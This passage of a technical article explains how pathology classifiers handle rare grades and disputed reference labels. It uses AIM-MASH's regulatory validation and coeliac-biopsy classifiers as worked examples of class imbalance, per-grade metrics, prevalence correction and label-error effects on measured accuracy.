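| 4 | 2,173 (35.0%) | 392 (30.3%) | 23 (3.6%) |
| No stage given | 1,607 (25.9%) | 0 | 12 (1.9%) |

The shortage of stage 0 images probably matters less for segmentation than the table suggests. The segmentation programs learn from pathologists' outlines of individual features, and a liver with stage 3 scarring also has unscarred areas. The scoring program learns from whole-slide stages, so it has only 59 stage 0 images to learn from.

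Only 10 of the 6,227 segmentation images (0.2%) had grade 3 for fat, but 209 of the 1,530 scoring images (13.7%) did, even though the agency describes the scoring images as a subset of the segmentation images. The extra grade 3 images may be among the 1,505 segmentation images with no fat grade. But different scorers may also have graded the two sets, and who does the grading can partly determine how rare a grade is. The inflammation grades also suggest different scorers, since 31.3% of the segmentation images had the top grade, compared with only 5.0% of the scoring images.

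The agency asked whether the system had been trained on enough examples of the rare grades. PathAI replied that it had used augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, for the segmentation programs. These copies add no new patients, and because PathAI altered every sample, the proportions of the grades stayed the same.

For the scoring program, PathAI drew images with a probability inversely proportional to the logarithm of their relative frequency. The agency gives no formula. If an image's chance of selection is proportional to 1 ÷ ln(n), where n is the number of training images at its stage, stage 0's share of the draws rises from 4.6% to 6.4% and stage 3's falls from 37.4% to 34.4%. The correction is mild, since full balancing would give each of the five stages 20%.

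The finished system was least consistent at the rare stages. PathAI scanned the same slides on three different days, and the program gave matching stages 92.6% of the time overall but 80.8% for stage 1, below the company's target of 85%. When three sites scanned the same slides, agreement was 86.8% overall and about 70% for stages 0 and 1. The estimates for those two stages come from 9 and 12 samples, so their margin of error is 25 to 30 percentage points. A shortage of training images may have caused the weakness, but the test set was too small at these stages to measure it reliably.

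The program did worse than individual pathologists on fat grade 1, even though that was the most common fat grade in its training data. PathAI has agreed to collect more cases of scarring stages 0 and 1 and of inflammation grade 0, and to compare the program's grades with a consensus.

### What a classifier learns about a rare grade

Suppose a certain appearance occurs in 60% of Marsh II biopsies and 10% of Marsh I biopsies, and Marsh I is 20 times as common. Among 100 Marsh II and 2,000 Marsh I biopsies, 60 Marsh II and 200 Marsh I biopsies will have this appearance. A classifier trained on them will learn that a biopsy with this appearance has a 77% probability of being Marsh I and will always predict that grade, although a Marsh II biopsy is six times as likely to have the appearance.

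Calling every biopsy with this appearance Marsh I is reasonable if the only goal is to be right as often as possible and the hospital has the same mix of patients as the training data. But the line between Marsh I and Marsh II can decide treatment, and this approach misses every Marsh II patient whose biopsy looks this way.

Probabilities estimated for rare grades are unreliable. If the training set has five Marsh II biopsies and three show a particular appearance, the estimated probability of that appearance in Marsh II is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. A large network can instead memorise the five slides, including features unrelated to the disease.

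A classifier cannot recognise a grade that was absent from its training data. CeliacNet, for example, was trained without Marsh II and so cannot recognise it. Adding an output for the missing grade does not help, because training only pushes that output towards zero.

### Measuring each grade separately

A classifier can have good overall accuracy and still fail on rare grades. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) used 547 breast slides to test classifiers built on four foundation models. Only 48 of the slides were labelled atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that lies between harmless changes and cancer. The classifiers were 74–77% accurate at sorting slides into benign, atypical and malignant, but their F1 score was 0.40–0.43 for the atypical group and 0.15–0.23 for atypical ductal hyperplasia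 alone. On average, they recognised 22% of the atypical ductal hyperplasia slides and classified 35% as benign.

Per-grade recall, the share of a grade's slides that the classifier gets right, reveals failures on rare grades. Balanced accuracy averages these recalls so that every grade counts equally. Studies of prostate biopsy grading often report quadratic weighted kappa instead, as *Efficient Self-Supervised Grading of Prostate Cancer Pathology* (2025) does.

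In this invented example, a classifier grades 200 slides on a scale that merges the subtypes of Marsh III:

| Correct grade | Slides | Graded 0 | Graded I | Graded II | Graded III | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 137 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97.9% |
| I | 20 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 35.0% |
| II | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| III | 36 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34 | 94.4% |

Accuracy is 89% and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92, but balanced accuracy is only 57% because the classifier never assigns Marsh II and finds only a third of the Marsh I slides. Kappa stays high because most mistakes are off by one grade and the two large groups at either end of the scale dominate the total. Like unweighted kappa, weighted kappa depends on the mix of grades in the test slides, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out.

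Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a quarter of it depends on only four Marsh II slides. The model got all four wrong, but its true recall on Marsh II could still be as high as 60%. Developers should therefore publish the full table of counts.

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade, also treats all grades equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common grades. *Fourier Transform Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) argues that weighted F1 is closer to real use, where some grades are more common than others. Weighted F1 is reasonable for counting errors, but it hides poor results on the rare grades, where mistakes are most likely. Hernandez and colleagues found that earlier papers on their dataset reported different kinds of F1 under the same heading.

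F1 also depends on how readily a classifier assigns the rare grade. Across the four training methods Hernandez and colleagues tested, F1 for atypical slides ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, while the area under the curve stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. They recommend reporting the area under the curve for each boundary between neighbouring grades, alongside the results for each grade.

### When rare grades also have wrong labels

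A few mislabeled biopsies from a common grade can outnumber the correctly labeled biopsies of a rare one. Suppose a training set has 400 biopsies that are truly Marsh I and 10 that are truly Marsh II. Scorers record 12 of the Marsh I biopsies (3%) as Marsh II, and two of the Marsh II biopsies as Marsh I. Only 14 of the 410 labels are wrong, but 12 of the 20 biopsies labeled Marsh II (60%) are really Marsh I.

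Giving rare grades more weight makes this worse. To balance the 390 biopsies labelled Marsh I against the 20 labelled Marsh II, a developer would count each of the 20 as 19.5 biopsies. The 12 wrong labels among them then count as 234. The share of the training weight that favours Marsh II for a typical Marsh I biopsy rises from 3% to 38%. *CARE* (2026) describes the same danger and adds that many methods cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that looks doubtful because its grade is rare.

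Ma and colleagues tested the combination on the colorectal patches described earlier. They removed training patches until the most common tissue type had 100 times as many as the rarest, then changed 20% of the labels in ways that depended on the image. Over the last five epochs, plain training averaged 82.5%. DISC averaged 88.2% and co-teaching 87.6%, but both did worse than plain training on the rare tissue types. CDR, which restrains the parts of the network that seem to be fitting wrong labels, averaged slightly less, 87.1%, but did better than plain training on every type. CDR discards no images, which probably explains the difference.

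### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can make rare grades count for more by resampling or reweighting. Resampling changes how often training uses each image, while reweighting multiplies the penalty on each image by a number that is larger for rare grades. If a developer resampled the AIM-MASH scoring images to make all stages equally common, each stage 0 image would appear about eight times as often as each stage 3 image.

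Such repetition encourages the network to memorise the few images of rare grades. Leaving out images of common grades avoids this but wastes data, as *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) notes. Class-balanced loss uses less extreme weights than simple inverse-frequency weighting, on the grounds that the thousandth example of a grade adds less information than the tenth. Focal loss ignores frequency and shrinks the penalty on images the classifier already gets right with confidence, which are mostly from common grades.

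Another option is to train the network on all the data without rebalancing, then freeze every layer except the last and rebalance only that one. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses this approach. The layers that recognise tissue learn from every image, and the extra weight given to rare images affects only a small number of adjustable values.

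Rebalancing the training data distorts a model's probabilities. If 5% of patients have a disease and a developer resamples until half the training cases have it, a patient whose true probability is 20% will get an output of about 83%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports the same effect in simulations and in a case study of ovarian cancer. Resampling did not improve the area under the curve. It improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but so did lowering the threshold for calling a case positive. The study used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network, so the result may not carry over fully to images. Moving the threshold is still easier to try first.

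Hernandez and colleagues rebalanced the training data by sampling all seven types of slide equally often, but the breast classifiers still produced the poor results above. All four foundation models failed on the same 40% of atypical slides, so combining them would probably help little.

The labels caused part of the problem, because the dataset labels each slide with its most severe lesion. Only 39% of the slides in which experts had outlined atypical ductal hyperplasia carried that label, and most of the others were labelled as cancer. Hernandez and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on the outlined regions, one for each pair of neighbouring diagnoses. At all four boundaries involving atypical tissue, these classifiers had an area under the curve 0.06 to 0.29 higher than the slide classifier achieved on the same regions. A single classifier trained on those regions to separate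 all seven types brought an improvement at only one boundary. Marsh labels have a similar weakness, since pathologists typically record the most abnormal area.

### Using the order of the grades

Ordinal methods use the fact that grades have an order. In *VL-OrdinalFormer*, a 2026 study of arthritis in knee X-rays, the classifier does not choose among K grades directly. It answers K − 1 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the grade is above a certain step:

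P(grade above k) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−zₖ))

Here zₖ is the network's raw output for question k. The final grade is the number of questions whose probability reaches a threshold. The six Marsh grades would require five questions, and every slide in the training set would help train the network on each one. The network can therefore learn a rare grade partly from slides of neighbouring grades.

The method can also output a rare grade to which the classifier gives a low probability. Suppose the probability is 0.95 that a biopsy is above Marsh 0, 0.55 that it is above Marsh I and 0.45 that it is above Marsh II, with lower values after that. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two probabilities pass and the method outputs Marsh II. But the probability of exactly Marsh II is only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Most of the probability is split between Marsh I, where the villi are normal (0.40), and the grades with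 atrophy (0.45). The median of several scorers' grades can produce Marsh II in a similar way when the scorers are split between normal villi and atrophy.

Results for rare grades are mixed. Hernandez and colleagues compared an ordinal penalty with a standard one in 30 paired training runs and found no difference. *Ordinal Label-Distribution Learning with Constrained Asymmetric Priors for Imbalanced Retinal Grading* (2025) reports that, in retinal photographs, corrections for imbalance such as focal loss raised balanced accuracy, but classifiers still handled the order of the grades poorly. The study's own method, which handles order and imbalance together, did better on both.

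A rare grade is easier to learn if its component features are common. *KOAL* (2026), a method for prostate biopsies, predicts the two Gleason patterns that make up the score and uses a fixed table to convert them into a grade group. The model can therefore learn each pattern from every grade group that contains that pattern. Marsh II could be treated the same way, since it combines the enlarged crypts found in Marsh III with the normal villi found in Marsh 0. In principle, a program that scored crypts, villi and lymphocytes separately could output Marsh II even if its training data contained no examples of that grade. Gruver and colleagues measured these features separately but had only two Marsh II biopsies, too few to test the idea.

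### When grades are more or less common in use

A classifier's probabilities reflect how common each grade was in training. If the grades occur at different rates in a hospital but each grade still looks the same, the change is called prevalence shift, and a formula can correct for it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) calls this prior correction:

Adjusted pₖ = pₖ × (qₖ ÷ πₖ) ÷ (sum over all grades j of pⱼ × (qⱼ ÷ πⱼ))

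Here pₖ is the classifier's probability for grade k, πₖ is that grade's share of the training data and qₖ is its share in the hospital. Jaeckle and colleagues' training slides were 22.3% coeliac, while 5.5% of the biopsies in the Cambridge audit showed active coeliac disease. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier trained on the first mix gives a slide a 60% probability of coeliac disease. In the audited hospital, the adjusted probability is

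0.6 × (0.055 ÷ 0.223) ÷ [0.6 × (0.055 ÷ 0.223) + 0.4 × (0.945 ÷ 0.777)] = 23%

If the developer resampled the data, π must be the grade shares after resampling, so that the formula corrects for the resampling. The formula cannot restore a missing grade, because its π would be zero. It also fails if the tissue itself differs, for example because more patients with obvious coeliac disease now skip the biopsy, leaving milder cases.

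A hospital can estimate q, the share of each grade among its own slides, by having an expert grade a random sample of them. Without expert grades, it can start from the shares in the training data, use them to adjust the model's predicted probabilities for many local slides, and average the adjusted probabilities to get new shares. It then repeats the adjustment with the new shares until they stop changing. Either estimate would be rough for Marsh II.

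*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image tasks and found that a change in disease frequency made calibrated probabilities, chosen thresholds and the usual performance scores unreliable. It recommends first estimating the local frequency, then recalibrating, resetting the threshold and choosing a performance measure suited to the new setting.

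Even with fixed sensitivity and specificity, the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is:

Share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × d) ÷ [sensitivity × d + (1 − specificity) × (1 − d)]

where d is the share of patients with the disease. In Jaeckle and colleagues' 2025 test, sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity 97.8%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients.

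| Share with coeliac disease | Correct positives | False alarms | Positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 191 | 18 | 92% |
| 13.7% (their test set) | 130 | 19 | 87% |
| 5.5% (Cambridge audit) | 53 | 21 | 72% |
| 1% (general population) | 10 | 22 | 30% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, but the positives include far fewer real cases. The last row would apply only if doctors biopsied people without any particular reason to suspect the disease. In that row, specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for 92% of positives to be correct. Raising the threshold could increase specificity, but the classifier would miss more mild cases.

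## Testing a classifier against labels that experts dispute

Testing a classifier means counting how often its output matches the reference label. If some of those labels are wrong, the measured accuracy can be higher or lower than the true accuracy, depending on whether the classifier and the labels are wrong on the same slides.

### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biopsy shows coeliac disease. It is right on a share a of the slides, and a share e of the reference labels are wrong. Its output matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors,

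Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier with a true accuracy of 95%, tested against labels of which 10% are wrong, scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. Out of 1,000 slides, it disagrees with the label on 140, and in 95 of those cases the classifier is right. A perfect classifier would score 90% on the same labels.

Researchers who know e can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

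Evaluators seldom know the label error rate precisely, and their estimate of a classifier's true accuracy is sensitive to it. With two grades, a measured accuracy of 86% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 10% of the labels are wrong, but 90% if 5% are. With more grades, measured accuracy is slightly lower for the same true accuracy and label error rate, because the classifier and the label can both be wrong without matching.

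Label errors lower measured sensitivity more than measured accuracy when the disease is uncommon. If 137 of 1,000 slides truly show coeliac disease and 2% of the labels in each group are wrong, about 17 healthy slides are labelled "coeliac" and about three diseased slides are not. A perfect classifier would match 134 of the 151 "coeliac" labels, so its measured sensitivity would be 89% even though it missed no cases.

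### Errors that the classifier and the labels share

The formula assumes unrelated errors, which is optimistic about the labels and pessimistic about the score. If b is the share of slides on which the classifier and the label are both wrong, then in general

Measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

| True accuracy | Wrong labels | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.5% (unrelated errors) | 86% |
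| 95% | 10% | 5% (all classifier errors shared) | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% (unrelated errors) | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% (all errors shared) | 100% |

A classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the labels' errors. If a tenth of the slides were mislabeled, a classifier that reproduced every label would score 100% despite being wrong on those slides, and it would outscore a more accurate classifier.

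This can happen when the same department labels the training and test slides. Test labels from another hospital remove the errors that come from one department's habits, but not those that most pathologists make. All five pathologists in the Taavela experiment misread the slanted section. A classifier trained on such readings would probably misread it too, and a test with labels from any of the five would count its answer as correct.

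### The 97.5% result for coeliac disease

Jaeckle and colleagues trained their 2025 classifier on 3,383 slides from four hospitals. They trained five versions, each with a different fifth of the slides held back, and accuracy on the held-back slides averaged 96.8%. They then tested the majority vote of the five versions on 644 slides from the Western General Hospital in Edinburgh, which had supplied no training slides. It matched the reference label for 97.5% of them, with an area under the curve above 99%. Given that 13.7% of the test slides were coeliac, the published rates correspond to 16 mismatches, made up of four missed coeliac slides and 12 false alarms.

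Accuracy did not fall at the new hospital, and it stayed above 94% for both sexes and every age group except 10 to 19, which had only 29 test slides. These results are much stronger evidence than CeliacNet's perfect score, which came from 15 patients.

If the classifier's errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels, a measured accuracy of 97.5% would mean that at most 2.5% of the test labels were wrong, because even a perfect classifier would disagree with every wrong label. Individual pathologists seem to make more errors than that. The four specialists who read 30 of the test slides agreed with one another on 90.3% of them, so they were wrong on at least about 5% on average. Either the test labels were better than one pathologist's reading of a slide, or the classifier shared some of the labels' errors.

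The labels were probably better, because when the original hospital report showed significant uncertainty, a specialist reviewed the case together with clinical data such as antibody and haemoglobin results, and gave a firmer diagnosis where possible. The 30 slides were also probably harder than the full set. A third of them had a diagnosis other than normal or coeliac disease, whereas most duodenal biopsies in ordinary hospital work are normal.

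Accuracy and agreement also measure different things, because a mistake by either of two pathologists can make them disagree. Two pathologists who would each score 95% against perfect labels agree on only 90.5% of slides if their errors are unrelated. A classifier's accuracy of 97.5% therefore can't be compared directly with a human agreement of 90.3%. A fair comparison would score the classifier and individual pathologists on the same slides against the same labels.

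### Why 30 slides cannot show equivalence

Jaeckle and colleagues measured how often the classifier agreed with the four pathologists on the 30 slides. It agreed with each pathologist 90.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.81. The pathologists agreed with one another at almost the same rate, also with a kappa of 0.81. A t-test, used to check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.965. The researchers concluded that the classifier performs at the level of a pathologist.

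A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the gap that runs from about 8 percentage points in the pathologists' favour to about 9 in the classifier's. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the test compared six agreement figures (one for each pair of pathologists) with four (one for each pathologist paired with the classifier) as if they were independent, although all ten came from the same slides and the same four pathologists.

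Smaller studies are less likely to detect a difference, so failing to find one does not prove that two readers are equal. To show equivalence, researchers have to state in advance how large a gap would matter, then collect enough slides for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall inside that margin. In a non-inferiority test, which is the one-sided version, they check only whether the new method is worse by more than the margin. If two agreement rates are both truly 90%, researchers need roughly 560 slides for each rate to have an 80% chance of showing that one is no more than five points below the other, or fewer if they use the same slides for both.

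Jaeckle and colleagues name label accuracy as their main limitation and concede that the 30-slide comparison "does not provide perfect ground truth diagnoses either". This evidence is too weak to support the suggestion in their abstract that the classifier could outperform pathologists.

### AIM-MASH against expert panels

PathAI tested its liver system on a much larger scale, with a margin set in advance. The European Medicines Agency, or EMA, describes a final validation with 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Three separate groups of pathologists graded them:

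- **Reference panels:** two panels of two liver specialists each, with a third specialist to break ties, supplied the reference labels. Each panel read about half of the slides.
- **Unaided scorers:** eight pathologists graded by eye, and at least three of them read each case.
- **Assisted scorers:** six pathologists reviewed the program's grades, with one final reading per case.

PathAI then calculated linearly weighted kappa between each group and the reference panels. The assisted scorers would pass if the confidence interval for the difference showed that their kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of the unaided scorers. PathAI justified this margin by noting that it is half the width of the conventional bands for describing kappa and similar to the spread it had found among pairs of its own pathologists, which was between 0.08 and 0.18 depending on the feature. The bands are arbitrary,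 so the second reason is much stronger.

The last column of the table comes from an extra analysis in PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), a set of answers to the EMA's questions. The analysis combined the unaided scorers' grades for each case into one, using the majority grade or, if there was none, the median.

| Feature | Assisted scorer | Unaided scorers, individually | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Unaided scorers, combined |
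|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.743 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.522 |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.719 |

Assisted scorers did better than unaided individuals on inflammation and ballooning, the features that pathologists find hardest, and equally well on fat and scarring. But drug trials generally rely on several pathologists, and the EMA pointed out that the program would replace the whole panel. Compared with the panel's combined grade, the assisted scorers were 0.067 lower for fat and 0.064 lower for scarring, and ahead only on ballooning. All four differences met the 0.1 margin. A trial that replaces its panel with one assisted pathologist probably loses a little accuracy on fat and scarring and gains consistency. When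 three sites scanned the same slides, the program gave matching grades 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of unaided pathologists matched on 45% to 70%.

Without a pathologist reviewing its grades, the program had kappas of 0.675, 0.416, 0.562 and 0.636, almost the same as the assisted scorers' kappas. The EMA asked for data to justify the pathologist's involvement. PathAI answered that future trials might bring new drugs or staining methods that the program handles badly, and that a pathologist has to check the sample and look for other diseases. Those are sensible reasons, but the validation provides no evidence that the review makes the grades more accurate.

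### What an overall kappa hides

The EMA also wanted to know which way the disagreements went, since kappa does not show this. In a second round of answers, PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* of January 2024, the company compared the assisted scorers' scarring stages with the panels'. The table counts the biopsies to which the assisted scorers gave a lower stage than the panel, the same stage or a higher one:

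| Panel's stage | Biopsies | Assisted scorer lower | Same stage | Assisted scorer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 170 | 34 | 59 | 77 |
| 2 | 384 | 78 | 177 | 129 |
| 3 | 559 | 61 | 444 | 54 |
| 4 | 304 | 62 | 242 | 0 |

The assisted scorers matched the panel on only 35% of stage 1 biopsies, compared with 60% for unaided scorers. They assigned stage 3 too often, to 648 biopsies compared with the panel's 559. This may be because stage 3 was the most common stage in the program's training data and stage 1 was scarce.

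Many MASH trials enrol patients at stages 2 and 3. The panel put 943 biopsies in that range and the assisted scorers put 944 there, but the panel placed 140 of the assisted scorers' 944 outside it. About 15% of the patients selected by the assisted scores would therefore not have qualified under the panel's.

PathAI also checked whether this would distort a trial's result. It took patients from two trials who had biopsies before and after treatment, and counted how many improved by at least one stage of scarring. The panel found improvement in 21.2% of patients, the assisted scorers in 24.4%, and the unaided scorers in 24.4% on average. These group rates are close, but the assisted scorers and the panel agreed on only 77.7% of individual patients. Chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is about 0.37. The unaided scorers agreed with the panel at a similar rate, 79.2%. This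 much disagreement is acceptable in a trial that needs only the average, but not for a doctor deciding whether one patient has improved.

### The ballooning map that missed its target

Besides grades, AIM-MASH produces coloured maps, called overlays, showing where it detected each feature. PathAI tested them on 160 squares of tissue per feature, each half a millimetre wide. Three liver pathologists judged whether each overlay marked enough of the feature and whether it marked too much. The overlays would pass only if the lower end of the confidence interval for each success rate was above 85%.

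Every map passed except the one for ballooning, which found enough of it in 87% of cases (confidence interval 83.3% to 91.3%). Two pathologists judged that map successful in 96% and 94% of cases, and the third in 72%. The third saw ballooning in 69% of the squares, compared with 57.5% and 44% for the other two, and was counting a type of cell that neither the other pathologists nor the program classified as ballooned. Of the squares where at least one pathologist saw ballooning, all three saw it in only 55%.

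The EMA wrote in its opinion that the study formally failed, but it accepted the maps because a pathologist also reads the slide. PathAI attributed the failure to the lack of an agreed definition of ballooning, citing a 2022 study in which specialists marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide and agreed unanimously on one of them. This explanation is plausible, although a developer could use it to excuse almost any failure on a disputed feature. If the third pathologist's idea of ballooning is right, the map misses more than a quarter of the cases.

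### The one-point rule

The assisted pathologist sees the program's grade before signing off the case but may not change it freely. If the pathologist's own grade is within one point of it, the program's grade stands. If the gap is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists disagree, the first pathologist's grade is final. The company wanted this restriction because free editing would bring back the individual habits that the program is supposed to remove.

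People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A pathologist who would have written stage 1 on an unmarked slide may look at a suggested stage 2 and find reasons for it. The rule adds to this effect, because a pathologist who disagrees by one point still cannot change the suggestion. In the validation, one-point disagreements with the program occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%. The program's score therefore stands in nearly all disagreements. One point is also the change that matters most, since trials commonly count a fall of one scarring stage as a success.

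The rule also inflates agreement among assisted pathologists. When several of them reviewed the same slides, their kappas with one another ranged from 0.91 to 1, compared with −0.05 to 0.74 among unaided pathologists. The assisted pathologists started from the same suggested grade and could rarely depart from it, so their agreement was almost guaranteed.

The European Medicines Agency was concerned that the program would in effect score most slides in a trial, while people scored only those where they rejected its grade. It still accepted the workflow, noting that PathAI would monitor rejections and had so far recorded a negligible number. It also advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the program's grades instead of human grades for the rejected slides. That check covers only the few slides where the pathologist overruled the program. A better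 check for anchoring would be to have pathologists grade a random sample of slides before seeing the program's grades, and to repeat this during each trial.

### What the regulators qualified

The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion qualifying AIM-MASH in February 2025, so it can accept evidence produced with the tool when a company applies to sell a drug. The opinion covers AIM-MASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in choosing patients and measuring results in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. It applies to slides from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2, and to a locked version of the program. Companies must document even minor changes, and major ones may require a new qualification. The EMA said in its news release that one pathologist checking the program's readings gives less variable results than the usual consensus of three. PathAI generated all the validation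 data in the United States, so the agency recommended including pathologists from other regions in future validation.

In the United States, the FDA (2025) announced its own qualification on 8 December 2025, the first it had given to an AI tool for drug development. It also limited the tool's use to MASH trials and made pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. The FDA said it based the decision on assisted pathologists agreeing with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. This claim is more modest than superiority and fairly summarizes the results for fat and scarring. PathAI (2025) now calls the qualified product AIM-MASH AI Assist.

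Neither decision covers diagnosing patients in ordinary hospital care. A coeliac classifier that made diagnoses there would need approval as a medical device, under different rules.

### What regulators ask of reference labels

For such devices, the FDA's main statistical guidance on reference labels dates from 2007. It reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. For comparisons with a weaker reference, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The calculations are the same, but these terms do not imply that the reference is correct. PathAI followed this practice in its answers to the EMA, explaining that an "imperfect" gold standard makes the figures hard to interpret as true sensitivity and specificity.

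The guidance also warns against rechecking only the slides on which a test and its reference label disagree. Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 slides, the labels are wrong on 100, and both are wrong on 40. They disagree on 70 slides, and the classifier is right on 60 of those. If an expert corrects the labels of these 70 slides, the classifier's measured accuracy rises from 93% to 99%, although its true accuracy is 95%. The expert never sees the 40 slides on which both are wrong, so any recheck should include a random sample of the slides on which the two agree.

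In draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI, the FDA asks developers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they dealt with equivocal cases. If clinicians supplied the labels, the FDA also asks developers to report how much the clinicians varied.

During its review, the EMA similarly asked PathAI for results both overall and for each grade, and for a comparison with a panel as well as with individuals. It also asked PathAI to account for slides with no score. PathAI replaced the missing scores with the worst possible values for the assisted scorers and the best possible values for the unaided ones, and the assisted scorers still met the margin on all four features.

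The EMA was concerned that AIM-MASH's kappas for fat and scarring were well below those in the studies by Kleiner's group. PathAI first replied that both sets of kappas used linear weights, but in January 2024 it corrected this, because Kleiner's group had used a different method that tends to give higher values. The published opinion still contains the earlier explanation, so its comparison probably makes AIM-MASH look worse than it is.

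### Checks that do not rely on grades

All these tests compare one set of opinions with another. Developers can also check whether a classifier's grades predict something no scorer judged, such as blood test results, liver stiffness or the patient's later outcome.

The most accessible check for coeliac disease is the antibody test. If a classifier diagnoses the disease in patients whose reference labels are negative, and most of those patients have high antibody levels, those labels are probably wrong. The check is weaker if the antibody result helped determine the label, as it did for some of the uncertain cases in Jaeckle and colleagues' dataset. It also fails for patients who have the disease without the antibodies. Recovery on a gluten-free diet is better evidence, but it takes months and not everyone's intestine heals.

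For liver disease, the strongest check is whether patients with higher grades go on to develop liver failure or die. Iyer and colleagues reported that AIM-MASH's continuous scores predicted which patients with stage 3 or stage 4 scarring would get worse, and that the scores correlated with non-invasive markers of liver disease. These results show that the scores reflect patients' liver disease, but not that the stages are correct. A program that scored every biopsy half a stage too high would rank patients in the same order and predict their outcomes equally well.

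Outcomes also test some features better than others. In *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality*, an interview with a liver specialist, Joszt and Younossi (2026) report that the stage of scarring is the strongest independent predictor of death in MASH, and that the presence of MASH alone does not predict mortality once researchers account for scarring. Deaths can therefore help to validate scarring stages, on which AIM-MASH only equalled individual pathologists, but they are of little use for validating grades of ballooning and inflammation, on which it did better.

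Drug trials provide another check because a classifier that measures disease properly should separate patients on an effective drug from those on a placebo. The EMA's opinion describes several trials that researchers regraded with AIM-MASH alone. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, AIM-MASH grades showed that MASH had resolved without worse scarring in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo. The central pathologist's figures were 25% and 6%, and a second reader's were 21% and 3%. A phase 3 trial of the same drug gave the same overall result with either method, although the agency could not tell how the researchers had selected the biopsies for regrading.

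Other trials are harder to interpret. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was statistically significant with the program's grades but not with the pathologists'. The program may have detected an effect hidden by noise in the human grades, or it may have produced a false positive, and the trial can't show which. In a trial of semaglutide, the program's grades showed a clearer relationship between dose and response than the pathologists' did, but smaller effects at the lower doses. The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions, which is evidence against a consistent bias towards finding that drugs work. But these comparisons concern group averages, and a program can get an average right while misgrading many individual patients.

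Liver stiffness can be measured without a biopsy. A device sends a vibration through the liver and measures its speed, which is higher in scarred tissue. In August 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted a letter of intent to qualify this measurement as a stand-in for deaths and serious liver events in trials of patients with moderate to advanced scarring but no cirrhosis. Acceptance only starts the process, which took more than five years for AIM-MASH after PathAI submitted its first letter to the FDA in April 2020. Stiffness is also an imperfect check on a biopsy grade because inflammation can stiffen the liver too, and the device measures much more tissue than a needle removes.

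Regulators had still not accepted such tests as a general replacement for biopsy in drug trials by November 2026, when *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition* (Loomba, 2026) discussed what acceptance could require.

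## Classifiers and grading habits at other hospitals

A classifier often does worse at a hospital that supplied none of its training slides. The images there may look different because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. Some grades may be more or less common because the hospital sees different patients. The scorers may also apply the scale differently, so the same slide would get a different grade.

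Developers can see a change in the images, and they can correct for a change in the frequency of grades with the formula given earlier. A difference in grading habits is easier to miss because it isn't visible in the slides. Developers see only a low score, which they may blame on the classifier.

### When local scorers follow another rule

Suppose hospital A counts villi as atrophic when the villus-to-crypt ratio is below 3:1, and hospital B only when it is below 2:1. Pathologists use both cut-offs. A classifier trained on A's labels learns to apply A's cut-off without error. Hospital B then tests it on 1,000 biopsies, of which 100 have a ratio below 2:1, 80 a ratio between 2:1 and 3:1, and 820 a higher one. The classifier reports atrophy in 180 biopsies, and B's pathologists report it in 100. Measured against B's labels, the classifier has 80 false positives and a specificity of 91%, even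 though it applied A's cut-off correctly to every biopsy.

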